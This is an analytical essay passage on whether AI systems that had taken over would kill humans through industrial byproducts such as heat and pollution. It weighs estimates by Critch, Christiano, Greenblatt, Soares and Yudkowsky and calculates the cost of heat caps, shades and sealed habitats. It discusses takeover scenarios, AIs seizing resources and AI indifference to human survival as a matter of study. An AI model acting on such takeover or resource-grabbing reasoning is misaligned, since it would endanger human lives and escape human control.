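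Most of the causes on Soares's list involve taking resources or removing a threat, so his argument doesn't depend on the byproduct claim. But byproducts would probably kill people much sooner than a shell of solar collectors around the sun would. An industry that gave off enough heat to ruin the world's harvests would be using less than one part in 70 billion of the sun's output. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, makes a similar point in reply to Soares's post. He considers a climate wrecked by fast industrial growth more important and more plausible than the shell.

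### Critch's probabilities

Critch's production web scenario ends with people short of farmland, water and oxygen. In 2024 he estimated a chance of about 35% that people would lose control of one of the first general AI systems and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance to extinction through a gradual handover, in which automated industries would come to support one another without people, and pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict would kill the last humans between 2040 and 2050. His total for extinction is therefore 85%. If people survive the early danger, the chance that the handover kills them is 77% on his estimates (50 out of the remaining 65).

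These numbers don't show the chance of death from byproducts. Critch doesn't divide the 50% between pollution, depletion and war, and his 35% already includes cases in which an escaped AI kills people through industrial growth.

The expansion would have to be fast to meet Critch's dates, but not impossibly fast. Even Binder's slowest automated economy, which doubles every 2.2 years, would grow 250-fold in 18 years, so one that began by 2032 could be that large by 2050. But the results in the table suggest that pollution and heat from an industry of that size would be more likely to cause a mass extinction with survivors than to kill everyone. Critch's forecast therefore relies heavily on war, or on machines taking what the survivors need.

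Readers also asked why people who still controlled their machines would let this happen, since nearly everyone with power would oppose extinction. Critch thinks people would need to keep real economic power over the machines, and hopes that industries such as healthcare, whose final customers are human, will help them keep it. At Binder's slowest rate, industry would take about ten years to grow from 10 to 250 times today's size, so people would see the damage coming. In Critch's story they do see it, but can no longer shut the factories down.

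### The argument that sparing people costs almost nothing

Christiano mainly objects that Soares's post leaves out quantities. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay its growth by "more like a month than a year". With so little to gain, he argues, even a tiny preference about people would determine whether the AI spared them. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting strangers, respecting gods that most people don't believe in and being kind to animals.

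In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would probably slow an industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. That delay would reduce what the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

A short calculation gives a similar answer. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space lost is about

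3 ÷ 16,500,000,000,

or one part in 5.5 billion.

One of the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that the loss from delay is small only as a share. Reachable space contains very roughly 20 billion large galaxies, so a year's delay puts three or four of them out of reach, each with about a hundred billion stars. An AI that slightly liked having people around, but preferred one more galaxy, would always take the galaxy. Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI sets aside a small share of its resources for people, however much it has. He concedes that an AI that valued only the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone.

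In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky makes the objection by comparing sunlight to money. If an AI left a gap in its shell of solar collectors just big enough to keep the Earth lit, it would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it could collect. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky is right that Arnault won't send you $77 because you ask, but Arnault's family and company also pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. The comparison shows that being able to give something easily isn't a motive for giving it, but doesn't show that the very rich have no motives for giving.

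Greenblatt at first estimated about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive might be its own or come from trade with distant civilisations that wanted people to live, including some that the AI could never contact but might bargain with by predicting their choices. He thought there was about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. He estimated that if AIs took over, industrial expansion would have about a 25% chance of killing most people and a 15% chance of killing everyone. In the comments he later raised the last two estimates to about 35% and 25%.

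Soares doubts that it would help if an AI cared slightly about people. In his reply to Greenblatt, he says that a weak preference about people would probably become distorted, and that the people now alive would be unlikely to be what satisfied it best. He told Clearer Thinking that people once had some use for wolves and bred them into dogs. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, adds that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient way to do almost anything. That argument defeats the hope that a superintelligence would find people useful, but it has less force against Greenblatt's hope that an AI might respect what existing people want, as a decent person would leave a harmless stranger alone.

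Although Christiano estimates that sparing humans would take few resources, in reply to Soares he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he says he now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, after which "most people could die".

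### What a heat cap, a shade or sealed habitats would cost

Waste heat is a good test of the low-cost argument because filters can't remove it. Suppose an AI limited industry on Earth to 25 times today's energy use, or 500 TW, which would warm the planet by about 0.8 K. Further growth would have to take place in space. Growing from 25 to 2,500 times today's size takes 6.6 doublings, so the cap would delay the industry by

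6.6 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

If machines doubled every year on Earth and every two years in space, the delay would be 6.6 years. Christiano's one-month delay would require machines in space to take only four or five days longer to double than machines on Earth, or industry to double every few weeks. Greenblatt allows a delay of up to three years for leaving the whole Earth intact, which fits a doubling time about five months longer in space.

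Even a 6.6-year delay would lose an AI only about 1.2 billionths of the space it could reach, so the argument that a cap on industry sacrifices little holds for an AI that is willing to wait. It fails for one that cares only about output in the next decade or so. By the time an uncapped industry had grown 2,500-fold, a capped one would have grown only 250-fold, so that AI would be giving up about nine-tenths of the output it cares about.

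A shade in space would take far less energy. Cancelling the heat of an industry 250 times today's size would require a shade of about 5 million square kilometres. At 10 grams per square metre, it would weigh around 50 million tonnes. If making and launching each kilogram took 2,000 megajoules, the shade would take 10²⁰ joules, or about six hours of the industry's energy. An impatient AI that cared slightly about people might well build one. The shade wouldn't stop acid or toxic metals, though, and machines would have to maintain it for as long as the industry kept running.

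Sealed habitats would protect people from all of these. Crops under electric lamps turn perhaps 1.5% of the electricity into food energy, so feeding one person takes about 8 kilowatts. At 10 kilowatts each for food, air, water and cooling, 8.2 billion people would need 82 terawatts. Suppose also that each person's share of the buildings weighed 134 tonnes, the mass of everything people have built so far divided by the population, and took 5 megajoules per kilogram to make. The last column shows how long an industry that doubles every year would take to make up for the power the habitats used.

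| Size of industry | Energy to build habitats for everyone | Share of power to run them | Delay from running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months of output | 41% | 9 months |
| 250 times | 13 days of output | 1.6% | 8 days |
| 2,500 times | 1 day of output | 0.16% | Less than a day |

These figures support Christiano and Greenblatt if the machines start building before the harvests fail and can finish in time. The figures don't include the work of moving billions of people, many of whom would refuse to go. Sealed habitats can also run short of oxygen. In Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, soil microbes used up so much oxygen that the operators had to pump more in. Machines with plenty of power could solve the problem the same way.

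An AI that cared only slightly about humans might not save everyone. Keeping 10,000 people alive would take only 100 megawatts, about one part in 50 million of the power of an industry 250 times today's size. An AI that wanted humanity to continue, but cared little about which people survived or how many, could let billions die. Greenblatt also accepts that an AI with only a tiny motive might keep people in shelters while it boiled the oceans. An AI would have to care more to protect wheat fields and forests outdoors than to protect people indoors, though he still expects that to take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

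### When several industries compete

All these estimates assume that one system decides for the whole industry. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would barely affect the industry as a whole, but a single competitor that waited could lose its share of everything. Soares expects less conflict of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly.

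Competition discourages some ways of sparing people more than others. Suppose ten equal industries together use 250 times today's energy. If one shut down, the warming would drop only from 8 K to about 7.2 K, and the other nine would divide up its markets and mines, so none has much reason to go first. But any one of them could build habitats or a shade by itself, and the people inside the habitats would live whatever the other industries did. If one industry paused for a month to build them while its rivals doubled every year, each rival would grow about 6% during the pause. A competitor could bear that in peacetime, but might not in a war between equals.

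The rivals could instead agree to cap the heat they release. Heat is hard to hide because even a buried fusion plant warms the ground or a river, and satellites could detect large violations. An agreement would still need machines willing to punish violators, and at least some of those machines would have to care whether people lived or want a cool planet for themselves.

### Strict indifference and slight concern

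Suppose w is the share of its resources that an AI would give up to keep people alive, and c is the share that this would cost. It spares them if

w > c.

If c is a billionth, a w of one millionth is a thousand times as much as people need. But if w is zero, the system is strictly indifferent and wouldn't spend six hours' energy on a shade or a dollar on a filter. It wouldn't go out of its way to do harm either, so people would survive wherever the cheapest design happened to be clean.

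The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what an AI would care about, and hardly at all about chemistry or heat. Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes a complete lack of care nearly certain. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing could plausibly leave an AI with enough concern to avoid an extinction that would take almost no resources to prevent. Christiano is right that complete indifference is a strong assumption about a system trained on human writing. But Soares's worry about distortion is also reasonable, since nobody has observed how such a system's values change as it becomes far more capable than people.

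An AI could also care slightly and still never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out aims that take very few resources but are unrelated to their other work, though he thinks it unlikely that a capable AI would be as bad at this. The shade would take only six hours' energy, but some part of the industry would have to arrange it before the harvests failed.
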